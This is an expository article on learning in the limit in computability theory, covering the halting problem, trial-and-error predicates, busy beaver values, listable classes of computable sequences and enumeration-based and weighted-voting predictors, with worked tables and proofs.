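# Learning in the Limit and Effective Design: Why Some Classes of Computable Sequences Can Be Learned but Not Listed by Any Fixed Procedure

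## Programs, the halting problem and learning in the limit

Learning in the limit is a mathematical model of learning from examples that E. Mark Gold developed in the 1960s within computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what programs can do. A learner sees an infinite sequence of numbers one term at a time and, after each term, outputs a program as its guess at the rule behind the sequence. It succeeds if it eventually settles on one correct program. Some classes of sequences have a learner that succeeds on every member, although no procedure can list working programs that cover the class. The standard examples come from the halting problem, which no program can decide but a very simple program can guess correctly in the long run.

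### Numbered programs and step counts

Every program in a given programming language is a finite text, so we can list all programs, shorter texts first and texts of equal length in alphabetical order, and number them from 0. Inputs and outputs are also natural numbers, so a program can take the number of any program, even its own, as input. The choice of language doesn't matter much, since a compiler can translate one general-purpose language into another. Kötzing's (2012) lecture notes, *Limits of Computational Learning*, use Turing machines and begin with standard facts about such numberings, including that a universal program can simulate any other program when given its number. Every program also has infinitely many equivalents with different numbers, since adding useless lines changes its text but not what it does. This matters for learning because a learner's guess is a program number,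 so two different guesses may describe the same sequence.

A total program finishes and gives an output on every input, while a partial program may run forever on some inputs. A sequence is computable if some total program outputs its n-th term when given n. The squares and the primes are both computable.

The step count of program p on input x is the number of steps p takes to finish on x, and it is undefined if p never finishes. A program can always determine whether p stops on x within t steps by running p for t steps. But no program can determine, for every p and x, whether p ever stops on x.

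### The halting problem

Let K, the halting set, contain the number of every program that eventually stops when run on its own number. Suppose some total program H decides K, so that H outputs 1 on x if x is in K and 0 if it is not. Let D be a program that runs H on its input x, then loops forever if H outputs 1 and stops if H outputs 0. Let d be the number of D. If D stops on input d, then d is in K, so H outputs 1 on d and D loops forever. If D does not stop on input d, then d is not in K, so H outputs 0 on d and D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H does not exist.

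Deciding whether program p stops on input x is at least as hard as deciding K, which is the case where x equals p. No program can decide which programs are total either. Given x, one can mechanically write a program that ignores its own input and runs program x on x. This new program is total exactly when x is in K, so a test for totality would also decide K. Kötzing proves that no computable translation turns questions about totality into questions about halting. Totality is in this sense the harder problem, which is one reason why listing total programs is difficult.

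### Getting the answer right in the end

No program decides K, but a program can produce answers that are eventually correct. Given x, it runs program x on its own number one step at a time. After each step, it outputs "no" if program x has not stopped yet and "yes" if it has. If program x stops at step 4, the outputs are no, no, no, yes, and yes from then on. If program x never stops, every output is "no". In both cases, the outputs settle on the correct answer after at most one change.

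There is no signal that they have settled. After three steps the two runs above look exactly alike, and for any number of steps there are stopping programs that take longer, so a "no" is never certain. A "yes" is certain as soon as it appears. An example about birds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* has the same structure. An ornithologist who conjectures that all ravens are black, and drops the conjecture on meeting one that is not, ends up with the right answer whatever the ravens are like. A colleague who refuses to go beyond the evidence avoids error but never answers if every raven is black.

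Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam defined this kind of procedure in general terms in papers that appeared back to back in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, modifies an ordinary decision procedure by letting it "change its mind" any finite number of times and dropping the requirement that we can tell whether it has finished. Even once the output is right, he writes, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". A property of numbers is a trial and error predicate if there is a total program f, with two inputs x and y, such that f(x, y) is 1 for all large enough y when x has the property and 0 for all large enough y when it does not. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, describes the same idea for functions and sets. An algorithm produces an infinite sequence of guesses,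 and it solves a problem in the limit if, from some point on, the guesses are all correct and all the same.

Putnam showed that the trial and error predicates are exactly those that a program could decide if it had access to correct answers about K. One half of this is easy to see. Given the program f, such a program can ask whether f(x, y) ever changes its value after y = 0, then whether it changes after y = 1, and so on. Each of these is a halting question, because a search for a change stops precisely if there is one. Eventually the answer is no, and the value of f at that point is the final one. Terwijn (2002), in *Learning and Computing in the Limit*, credits the equivalence to an earlier result of the logician Joseph Shoenfield, of which Gold was apparently unaware.

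Putnam also counts how often the guess changes. For the halting set, one change is enough. Two are enough for the property "program x stops on input 0 but not on input 1". The guess starts at "no", switches to "yes" if the program stops on 0 while its run on 1 is still going, and returns to "no" if that run stops too. Putnam shows that the properties with a fixed bound on the number of changes, the same for every x, are exactly the combinations (by "and", "or" and "not") of properties that, like halting, a search can confirm. Other problems have no obvious bound of this kind. One is finding the smallest program number that produces a given x, which Van der Mude (2013), in *Computing in the Limit*, lists among problems that are solvable in the limit but not computable. A learner can start from a program that prints x and replace it whenever a smaller one is found to produce x. The guess can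 only go down, so it changes finitely often, but the number of possible changes grows with the starting point.

### Learners and their guesses

In these examples the input is a single number, known from the start. In learning, the input is an infinite sequence, and only a finite part of it is available at any time. A learner is a program that reads the first n terms of a sequence, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and outputs a program number as its guess each time. A mind change is a step at which the learner replaces its guess with a different one. By a convention that Terwijn records, moving from an initial "no guess yet" to a first guess does not count.

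A learner learns a sequence in the limit if there is a point after which it always outputs the same program number e, and program e computes the whole sequence. It learns a class of sequences in the limit if it does this for every member of the class. This criterion is called EX, for "explain", a name that Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, trace to John Case and Carl Smith. Guesses before convergence are unrestricted, so they may contradict terms the learner has already seen, or be partial programs that do not compute a full sequence.

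Requiring the learner to be total does not reduce its learning power. Zeugmann and Zilles include Gold's proof of this. If a guess takes too long to compute, a modified learner outputs the most recent guess it has computed and catches up later. It reaches the same final guess, possibly with some delay.

Behaviourally correct learning, or BC, is a weaker requirement. From some point on, every guess must be a correct program for the sequence, but the learner may keep switching between different correct programs forever. Zeugmann and Zilles credit the formal definition for sequences to Janis Barzdin and the term to Case and Smith.

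### A small case in full

Kötzing gives a learner for the class of all sequences that are zero from some point on, such as 3, 0, 5 and then only zeros. The learner removes any zeros at the end of the data and guesses the program that outputs the remaining terms followed by zeros forever. On this example, it behaves as follows.

| Terms seen | After removing final zeros | Sequence that the guessed program computes | Mind change |
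|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | – |
| 3 | 3 | 3, 0, 0, 0, … | yes |
| 3, 0 | 3 | 3, 0, 0, 0, … | no |
| 3, 0, 5 | 3, 0, 5 | 3, 0, 5, 0, 0, … | yes |
| 3, 0, 5, 0 | 3, 0, 5 | 3, 0, 5, 0, 0, … | no |
| 3, 0, 5, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 5 | 3, 0, 5, 0, 0, … | no |

The learner changes its guess only at nonzero terms, once for each. Every sequence in the class has only finitely many nonzero terms, so the guess stops changing after the last one, and the final guess is correct.

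Removing the zeros makes this learning in the limit, because it lets the guesses settle on a single program. Suppose the learner kept the zeros and guessed "exactly the terms seen so far, then zeros". After the 5 in the example, every guess would still compute the right sequence, so the learner would be behaviourally correct. But each program would contain a longer list than the last, so its number would keep changing.

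One can repair the defect in this class but not in general, because no procedure can always tell whether two programs compute the same sequence. Suppose a learner settles on a program that is right except at finitely many places, where it gives wrong values or runs forever. The learner may be unable to find all of those places, but it can add the observed terms to the program as a table that overrides it. Once the table covers the last error, every later guess is correct, though each is a new program with a longer table. Kötzing uses this method to show that behaviourally correct learning covers everything that one can learn in the limit up to finitely many errors. He also proves that some classes are learnable in the behaviourally correct sense but not in the limit.

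### What the learner cannot announce

Nothing in the table marks the row at which learning is complete. The rows after the 5 look final, but so did the row for 3, 0. No learner for this class can always announce correctly that it has finished. Suppose one could, and that it receives only zeros. The all-zero sequence is in the class, so after some number n of zeros the learner must announce that it has finished and give a program for that sequence. But the class also contains the sequence of n zeros, then a 1, then zeros forever. The learner would make the same announcement after the first n terms of that sequence, and it would be wrong. Zeugmann and Zilles present the general form of this argument, due to Rolf Lindner, which shows that learning with an announced finish is impossible for any class containing a sequence whose first n terms, for every n, are shared by another sequence in the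 class.

The same idea shows that no learner can learn this class with a fixed limit on its mind changes. We can feed it zeros until its guess is correct for the all-zero sequence, then a 1 followed by zeros until its guess accounts for the 1, and repeat this step with each new 1. Every new 1 forces at least one more change. For some classes, however, a learner can announce that it has finished. If the only candidates are "all zeros" and "all ones", one term is enough to tell which is correct.

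Learnability is a property of classes, and it is trivial for a single sequence. Any computable sequence has some correct program e, and the learner that always outputs e learns that sequence with no mind changes, even if nobody knows which number e is. Halting is similar, since for any one program either the constant answer "yes" or the constant answer "no" is correct, and the difficulty only appears when one procedure has to handle all programs. Learning becomes difficult when one learner must handle many sequences that share the same beginnings. Schubert (1974), in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, recalls Gold's two main results: every listable class, meaning a class whose members all appear in one computable list of total programs, has a learner that succeeds on it, but no learner succeeds on the class of all computable sequences.

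### Domination

Comparing classes of sequences often reduces to comparing how fast functions grow. One function dominates another if it is at least as large at all but finitely many inputs. For example, n² dominates 100n, although it is smaller for every n from 1 to 99. Given any computable list of total programs, there is a computable function that dominates every function on the list. Zeugmann and Zilles construct it by taking, at input x, the largest value that the programs in places 0 to x give on x. The program in place i is included for every x ≥ i, so the constructed function is at least as large as that program's function at all those inputs.

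Let s(x) be the number of steps program x takes on input x if it stops, and 0 if it does not. No computable function dominates s. If a computable function b did, one could run program x on x for b(x) steps and conclude that it never stops if it has not stopped by then. This would give the right answer for all but finitely many x, and a finite table could correct the exceptions, so the halting set would be decidable, which it is not.

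## Stating what it means that a sequence cannot be written down

Every computable sequence has a program, which is a finite text that someone could write down. The claim that some classes of computable sequences have a learner but no "design" doesn't contradict this, because it concerns a single procedure that has to work for a whole class. Similarly, every lock on a street can have a key even if no single key opens them all. The two statements about locks differ only in whether one chooses the lock or the key first.

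Logicians call this the order of quantifiers, the quantifiers being "for every" and "there is". It separates three claims about computable objects.

| Claim | In full | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Each member has a program | For every sequence f in the class, there is a program that computes f | True of every class of computable sequences |
| One procedure produces the n-th object | There is a program that, for every n, outputs the n-th object when given n | False for the halting tables and busy beaver numbers below |
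| One list covers the class | There is a computable list of total programs such that, for every f in the class, some program on the list computes f | False for the class of all computable sequences |

Someone who says that computable things "cannot be written down" must mean either that no single procedure produces them on demand or that no list includes them all.

### Finite halting tables

Let T(n) be the table that records, for each of the programs 0 to n − 1, whether it stops when run on its own number. T(n) has only n entries, so some program contains the whole table and prints it. Each table is therefore computable, but no single program turns every n into T(n). If one did, we could decide whether program x is in the halting set K by computing T(x + 1) and reading its last entry.

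A program that prints T(n) must have some information about halting built into it, but it needs much less than the n entries themselves. The number m of the n programs that stop is enough. The program can then run all n programs, one step of each per round, until m of them have stopped. Because exactly m programs stop, this point must come, and the remaining programs never stop.

Suppose the first eight programs behave as follows. (The step counts are invented, since the real ones depend on the programming language.)

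| Program | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at step | 3 | never | 1 | 40 | never | 7 | never | 212 |

After 40 rounds, programs 0, 2, 3 and 5 have stopped, and programs 1, 4, 6 and 7 are still running. Nothing observed so far distinguishes program 7 from the other three. Someone who knows that exactly five of the eight programs stop keeps running them. At round 212, program 7 becomes the fifth to stop, so programs 1, 4 and 6 will run forever and the table is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The number of programs that stop is at most 8, so it fits in four bits, while the table takes eight. For a million programs, the count takes 20 bits, compared with a million for the table.

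No program computes the count from n, because such a program could be used to compute the table. We can instead write one procedure for each possible count. For eight programs the count can be anything from zero to eight, so there are nine procedures, and exactly one of them prints the correct table. The procedure that assumes a count of four halts at round 40 and wrongly marks program 7 as never stopping. The one that assumes six waits forever for a sixth program to stop. For any n, we can write down n + 1 procedures, one of which is correct, but no general method identifies which one.

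A time limit would work as well as the count. Anyone who knows that none of the eight programs stops later than step 1,000 can run them all for 1,000 steps and fill in the table. A limit much higher than necessary still works, but a count that is off by one fails.

### Busy beaver machines

The best-studied time limits of this kind come from Turing machines. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, here each holding 0 or 1, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it reads one cell, and a rule for the current state and symbol either tells it to halt or determines what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. The busy beaver number S(n), which many authors write as BB(n), is the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced S in 1962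 as one of the simplest examples of an uncomputable function (bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*).

A machine with n states needs a rule for each of its 2n combinations of state and symbol, and each rule has 4n + 1 possible forms, so there are (4n + 1)²ⁿ machines, or about 17 trillion for n = 5. S(n) is therefore the maximum of a finite set of numbers, and for each n some program prints it. But no program computes S(n) from n. Such a program would give a time limit for every machine and so decide K, since for any program x we can build a machine that writes x on the empty tape and then runs program x on it. No computable function is always at least as large as S either, for the same reason that none dominates the step counts s(x).

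Quanta Magazine (2025) describes how individual values can, in principle, be found by listing all machines of a given size, simulating each one, discarding those that show signs of running forever, and recording the longest run among the rest. Discarding is the hard step because no test recognises every machine that never halts, so researchers have to find arguments that cover all the machines of one size.

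| States | S(n) | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 6, 21, 107 | proved |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | proved in 2024 |
| 6 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 | open |
| 215 | a definite but unknown number | not provable in standard set theory, if that theory is consistent |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state record machine in 1989, but nobody proved until 2024 that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. The machine's long run repeats one piece of arithmetic. Starting from 0, it replaces x by (5x + 18)/3 if x is a multiple of 3 and by (5x + 22)/3 if dividing x by 3 leaves remainder 1. It halts at the first x that leaves remainder 2. Aaronson (2024), in *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870*, lists the values, which begin 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and reach 12,284 before the machine halts. The number of steps per replacement grows like the square of x.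 There is no obvious way to predict when a remainder of 2 will turn up except by doing the arithmetic.

The online collaboration bbchallenge produced the proof after two years of work. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, and these machines are enough to represent all the others. General-purpose programs called deciders handled nearly all the machines that run forever. The simplest deciders check whether a machine returns to exactly the same situation or repeats the same moves while drifting along the tape. BusyBeaverWiki, the field's online reference work, lists 13 machines that no decider could handle and that needed individual proofs.

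A contributor known as mxdys wrote the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. According to the announcement, bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, the check takes about ten hours on an ordinary laptop, and independent experts confirmed that the formal theorem states the intended result. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, a different proof checker. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, records that the arguments for the last two machines were added by 25 July.

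The value of S(6) is unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the lower bound in the table, which mxdys established in June 2025. The notation 10↑↑8 stands for a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below it. The full expression uses that number as the height of a new tower, then does the same once more. In June 2024 researchers found a six-state machine, Antihydra, that halts only if a certain arithmetical process stops. The process resembles the one in the Collatz problem, which asks whether a number x always reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and replaces it with 3x + 1 when it is odd. Nobody can determine S(6) without also settling whether Antihydra halts, because a six-state machine that is still running after S(6) steps never halts.

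Even so, the number of undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent machines once, fell from 1,064 in late July 2026 to 797 on 30 September. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for September attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers.

At larger sizes, ingenuity is not enough to determine S. Mathematicians usually base their proofs on the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, ZF. One can build a Turing machine that works through every possible proof from these axioms and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. Let n be the size of this machine, and suppose someone proved from the ZF axioms that S(n) equals some number b. They could then run the machine for b steps, see that it has not halted and conclude that it never will. This would prove within ZF that ZF is consistent, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no such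 proof exists if ZF is consistent. So nobody can prove the value of S(n), or of S at any larger size, from the ZF axioms.

No one knows how small such a machine can be. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built one with 7,910 states in May 2016, and by August 2025 Andrew Wade had reached 432. Four further reductions came between 11 and 21 October 2026, two of them with the help of ChatGPT. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the smallest known machine, which has 215 states, and used Claude to produce a formal verification. These dates come from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, which also explains that the minimum is at least 6 because the proof for five states can be carried out in ZF. The minimum is therefore between 6 and 215, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

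S(215) is still a computable number, because some program prints it. The limit is on what anyone can prove about which program does. Similarly, some sequence predictors have power that no one can prove they have.

### Listable classes

Halting tables and busy beaver numbers come in a natural order, so we can ask for the n-th one. A class of infinite sequences may have no natural order, and a procedure can't output an infinite sequence in full. It can instead output a program that computes the sequence, so a list of sequences can be given as a list of programs.

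A class of computable sequences is listable if there is a computable list of total programs that includes at least one program for every member of the class. The family of all listable classes is called NUM. Stephan and Zeugmann, in *On the Uniform Learnability of Approximations to Non-Recursive Functions*, define it through a single total program ψ with two inputs. Such a program describes an infinite grid with ψ(i, x) in row i and column x, and a class is in NUM if some such grid contains every member of the class as a row. The two definitions are equivalent. Given a list of total programs, we can fill in the grid by running program i on x, which always finishes. Given the grid, we can compute a program for each row i.

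The list may repeat sequences and may include sequences from outside the class, so every part of a listable class is also listable, by the same list. But every program on the list must halt on every input.

The sequences that are zero from some point on form a listable class, because we can list all finite sequences of numbers and turn each into a program that prints its terms followed by zeros. A much larger example is the class of primitive recursive functions (Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues, 2014, *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*). These are the functions we can program using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop begins. Such programs always finish, and we can check that a program obeys the restriction by looking at its text, so they are easy to list. According to Stephan (2025), in *Recursion Theory*, the class includes most functions in everyday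 use. The best-known computable function outside it is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any primitive recursive function.

### Why no list covers all computable sequences

The class of all computable sequences is not listable. The proof uses Cantor's diagonal method. Take any computable list of total programs and write the sequences they compute as the rows of a grid. Suppose, for example, that the first four rows are the zero sequence, the squares, the primes and the powers of 2.

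| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 1 | 0 | **1** | 4 | 9 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 3 | **5** | 7 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | **8** |
| New sequence d | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Define a new sequence d by d(x) = ψ(x, x) + 1, which means going down the diagonal and adding 1 to each entry. Then:

1. d is computable. To find d(x), run program x of the list on input x and add 1. The run always finishes because every program on the list is total.
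2. d is not on the list. It differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1 and, in general, from row i in column i.

So every computable list of total programs misses at least one computable sequence. The proof gives a program for the missing sequence. If we put that program at the top of the list, the same construction produces another computable sequence that the new list misses. The argument also works for sequences of 0s and 1s if we let d(x) be 0 when the diagonal entry is 1, and 1 otherwise. The class of all computable 0–1 sequences is therefore not listable either.

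The argument does not rule out a list of all programs, because some programs are partial and leave entries in their grid missing. Numbering the programs from 0 gives such a list. We can still write a program that runs program x on input x and adds 1 to the result. This program has some number e, so it is row e of the grid. If it finished on input e, its output would have to equal itself plus 1, which is impossible. So it never finishes on e, and there is no contradiction because that entry is missing.

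We therefore have a complete list of candidates, which contains a correct program for every computable sequence, but we still have to separate the total programs from the rest. Bienvenu and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to learning all computable sequences at once. We can list the members of K by running all programs side by side and adding each one when it stops, but nothing similar works for total programs, which is one sign that totality is harder than halting. A program that has finished on its first million inputs may run forever on the next, so no finite amount of observation confirms that it is total. Diagonalization also rules out cleverer methods, because any method that accepted only total programs, and at least one for each computable sequence, would produce a list that the theorem rules out. Any list a procedure produces that contains only total programs must therefore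 omit some computable sequences, and Stephan connects this theorem with Alan Turing's remark that an infallible machine cannot also be intelligent.

One natural repair is to choose a computable time limit t, run program i on x for t(x) steps, and output 0 if it has not finished by then. Every program modified this way is total, so together they form a proper list. The list includes every sequence that some program computes within the limit t. But by the diagonal argument, for every computable t, the list omits some computable sequence that no program computes within that limit.

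Each time-bounded halting sequence has its own computable time limit and records which programs stop within it. Stephan and Zeugmann prove that, for suitable time limits, these sequences form a class that is learnable in the limit but not listable.

### What "designable" means

"Designable" is an informal word with no agreed mathematical definition. From here on, a class is designable if it is listable, meaning that it belongs to NUM. A designer of such a class can follow a fixed method that produces one program after another, all of which work, and every member of the class eventually gets a program.

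This standard is fairly generous, since it allows the designer unlimited time and any amount of surplus output so long as each program is total. It also covers a designer who accepts a program only when someone has proved from the ZF axioms that it always finishes. A machine can generate all such proofs one after another and list the programs they concern. If these proofs never lead to a false conclusion, every program on the list is total. The diagonal sequence for this list then has a total program that nobody can prove total in ZF. Stronger axioms would admit that program, but they would produce a new list with its own diagonal sequence.

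The answer changes under a weaker notion of designing a class. If it only requires that each member has a program, every class of computable sequences is designable and the question becomes trivial. The same happens if the list may include programs that run forever on some inputs, because a list of all programs then includes one for every computable sequence.

A stricter definition would require a list that contains the members of the class and nothing else. Fewer classes satisfy it. For example, the constant sequences x, x, x, … for all x outside the halting set K are listable in the sense of NUM, because they belong to the listable class of all constant sequences. But a list of exactly these sequences would give us a list of the programs that never stop when run on their own number. We could then decide K, which is impossible, by waiting for x to appear either on that list or on the list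 of programs that do stop.

A looser notion of a list still excludes faulty entries. For each 0–1 sequence, it requires only a procedure that eventually confirms every 1 and never confirms a 0. Stephan sets as an exercise the proof that all computable 0–1 sequences have a list in this sense. One solution is to take each program e and confirm place x only after program e has finished on all the inputs 0 to x, with outputs of 0 or 1, and has output 1 on x. If program e computes a 0–1 sequence, this confirms exactly its 1s. If program e doesn't finish on some input, or gives an output other than 0 or 1, the confirmations end there, and the resulting sequence is still computable because it has finitely many 1s. So every entry on the list describes a computable sequence, and every computable 0–1 sequence appears. However, when a place has not been confirmed, there may be no way to tell whether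 it holds a 0 or a 1 that will be confirmed later.

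## Learning a class that a procedure can list

A class is listable if all its members appear on a single computable list of total programs. Gold's method for learning such a class is called identification by enumeration. The learner guesses the first program on the list that agrees with all the terms it has seen. When a new term contradicts the guess, the learner moves down the list to the next program that agrees with all the terms so far.

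Suppose the target sequence belongs to the class, and let program n be the first on the list, counting from 1, that computes it. Each of the n − 1 programs above it computes some other sequence, so each has a first place where it differs from the target. Once the learner has seen the target up to and including the last of these places, it has ruled out all n − 1 programs. No term rules out program n, so the learner guesses program n from then on. Balbach (2026), in *Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions*, carried out this argument in the proof checker Isabelle.

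The method needs every program on the list to be total. To compare a program with the first m terms, the learner runs it on m inputs and waits for the results. If program 3 ran forever on one of those inputs, the learner would never get to program 4.

### An example with five programs

Take a list that begins with these programs.

| Place | Rule | First seven terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
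| 2 | Count upwards from 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | Most pieces of a pancake after 0, 1, 2, … straight cuts | 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 |
| 4 | Start at 1 and keep doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 |
| 5 | Most regions in a circle after joining 1, 2, 3, … points on its edge | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, 57 |

Suppose the target is the sequence in place 5 in the list. The learner can also predict each new term by running its current guess one term further.

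| Terms seen | Current guess | Forecast | Next term |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 (refutes program 1) |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 (refutes program 2) |
| 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 7 | 8 (refutes program 3) |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 | 32 | 31 (refutes program 4) |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 | 5 | 57 | 57 |

Doubling fits the first five terms, so the learner would have received the same five terms if doubling had been the target. In that case, its guess after four terms would have been final.

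The primitive recursive functions are a much larger listable class, so this method learns them too. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that the learner always finds a program that fits, because every finite string of terms begins some primitive recursive sequence. They also give an example of how long a learner can keep a wrong guess. The binary expansions of π and the fraction 47627751/15160384 start with the same bits, and both are primitive recursive. Given the bits of π, a learner with the fraction earlier in its list would guess the fraction first and drop it only when a later bit differed.

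The theorem puts no limit on the learner's computing time, and in practice the method is too slow to use. If the list is in order of program length, a 30-bit program can come after about a billion shorter ones.

### Counting errors

Each wrong forecast eliminates the current guess, so plain enumeration makes at most n − 1 errors when the target is program n. The example reaches this limit, with four errors for program 5. Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks note the same limit on the number of mind changes in their version of Gold's proof, in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*.

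This count does not depend on whether a program can produce the list. *When is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2024) uses the same method for any countable family of hypotheses, meaning any family whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The computable sequences are countable because the programs are. A learner with no computational limits could therefore learn all of them by enumeration, but a real learner cannot use this method because no program can produce the list. The paper also shows that a family need not be countable to be learned. For example, there are uncountably many rules that answer 1 at a single real number c and 0 everywhere else, but a learner who always answers 0 until the first mistake makes only one error.

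A guarantee of at most n − 1 errors is weak when the target is far down the list. Suppose that for each i from 1 to 999, program i gives a 1 at place i and 0 everywhere else, and that program 1,000 gives only zeros. If the target is all zeros, plain enumeration wrongly forecasts a 1 at each of the first 999 places. But at most one of the thousand programs gives a 1 at any place. A predictor that followed the majority of the programs not yet ruled out would therefore make at most one error, at place 999, where the two remaining programs disagree.

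Majority voting works well on any finite list of programs for 0–1 sequences. Whenever the forecast is wrong, at least half of the remaining programs were wrong too, and the predictor discards them. Starting from 1,000 programs, at most 500 remain after one error, then 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, so the predictor makes at most nine errors.

An infinite list has no majority in this sense, but we can give the programs unequal votes by giving program n weight 1/(n(n + 1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on) add up to 1. To forecast a term, the predictor considers only the programs that agree with the data so far. It compares the total weight of those that give 0 next with that of those that give 1, and forecasts the value with the larger total.

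Each wrong forecast eliminates the programs that made it, which have at least half of the remaining weight, so at most 1/2ᵏ of the original weight is left after k errors. The correct program is never eliminated, so its weight, 1/(n(n + 1)), is at most 1/2ᵏ, and therefore 2ᵏ is at most n(n + 1). For n = 1,000, this product is 1,001,000, which is less than 2²⁰, so the predictor makes at most 19 errors.

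This limit grows like 2 log₂ n, and weights that shrink more slowly lower it. Weights proportional to 1/n would give log₂ n plus a constant, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so these weights cannot be scaled to add up to 1. Weights proportional to 1/(n(log₂ n)²), with the numbering shifted by one to avoid dividing by zero, do have a finite sum. They give a limit of about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, which is 16 errors for n = 1,000. Weighted voting goes back to *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (Barzdiņš and Freivald, 1972), which used more refined weights to lower the limit to log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n plus smaller terms.

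No program can add up infinitely many weights exactly, so Freivalds and colleagues compute the totals approximately, with more precision after each error, and show that this adds at most one error. Zeugmann and Zilles present a version that avoids infinite sums. Their predictor gives equal votes to the programs in one block at a time, for example programs 5 to 16, then 17 to 256, then 257 to 65,536, and moves to the next block when every program in the current one has failed.

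| Method | Limit on errors for program n | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain enumeration | n − 1 | 999 |
| Equal votes in blocks | about 4 log₂ n | 30 |
| Weights 1/(n(n + 1)), approximate sums | about 2 log₂ n | 20 |
| Weights proportional to 1/(n(log₂ n)²), approximate sums | about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n | 17 |

No predictor can do much better than log₂ n on every list. For example, one list contains every finite 0–1 string, shortest first, each followed by zeros forever. The strings of up to eight bits fill the first 511 places. For any predictor, we can build an eight-bit string by choosing the opposite of its forecast at each step, so it makes eight errors on one of the first 511 sequences. Freivalds and colleagues prove more generally that there is a list on which the worst case among the first n programs always exceeds log₂ n − 3 errors.

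If the list is in order of length, a program with L bits has a place of at most about 2 to the power L. The logarithm of its place is then at most about L, so weighted voting makes little more than one error per bit of the shortest program for the target. Freivalds and colleagues apply the same idea to finite automata, machines with a fixed number k of internal states that respond to each input with an output. If there are two possible inputs, an exhaustive search through the machines can make on the order of kᵏ errors. Weighted voting makes about k log₂ k, and for large k no method improves on this in the worst case.

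### Turning forecasts into guesses

A predictor outputs terms, so it must be converted into a learner, which outputs programs. The learner guesses a program that prints the terms seen so far and then keeps extending them with the predictor's forecasts. It keeps this guess until a forecast fails, then writes a new program that includes the corrected data. It changes its mind once per error, so a learner can also succeed with roughly log₂ n mind changes.

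The drawback is that the final guess is a program containing the whole voting procedure, rather than an entry on the original list. Freivalds and colleagues prove that if the learner has to name a place on the list, some lists force it to change its mind a number of times proportional to n.

Those lists are hard to learn from because they contain repetitions. If a program can decide whether any two given places on the list hold the same sequence, the learner can wait until it has enough terms to tell apart all the different sequences in, say, the first million places. At most one of those sequences still fits, and the learner can move straight to it. In the five-program example, it would wait for six terms and then go straight to program 5. By choosing larger and larger batches, the learner can make its number of mind changes grow as slowly as desired. A predictor can't do this because it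 has to forecast every term and cannot wait.

### Every predictor that always answers comes from a list

The enumeration method gives no forecast if the data fit nothing on the list. One fix is to alternate the programs on the list with programs that output each finite string followed by infinitely many zeros. Every finite string of terms then fits some program, so every listable class has a predictor that always gives a forecast and makes only finitely many errors on each member of the class.

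Bārzdiņš proved the converse in 1972. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* gives the proof for 0–1 sequences, and the same proof works for sequences of numbers. Let P be a predictor that always answers and errs only finitely often on each member of a class.

1. List all finite strings of terms.
2. For each string, write a program that outputs the string and then follows P's own forecasts forever. It takes the forecast for the next term, adds it to the string, asks P for the term after that, and so on. This program is total because P always answers.
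3. Let f be a member of the class, and let s be the beginning of f up to and including the last term that P gets wrong. After s, every forecast is correct, so the program that starts from s computes f.

The programs from step 2 form a computable list of total programs that includes one for every member of the class, so the class is listable.

For example, suppose P always predicts that the last term will repeat. The string 3, 0, 5 then gives the sequence 3, 0, 5, 5, 5 and so on. The full list contains exactly the sequences that are constant from some point on, which are also exactly the sequences on which P makes only finitely many errors.

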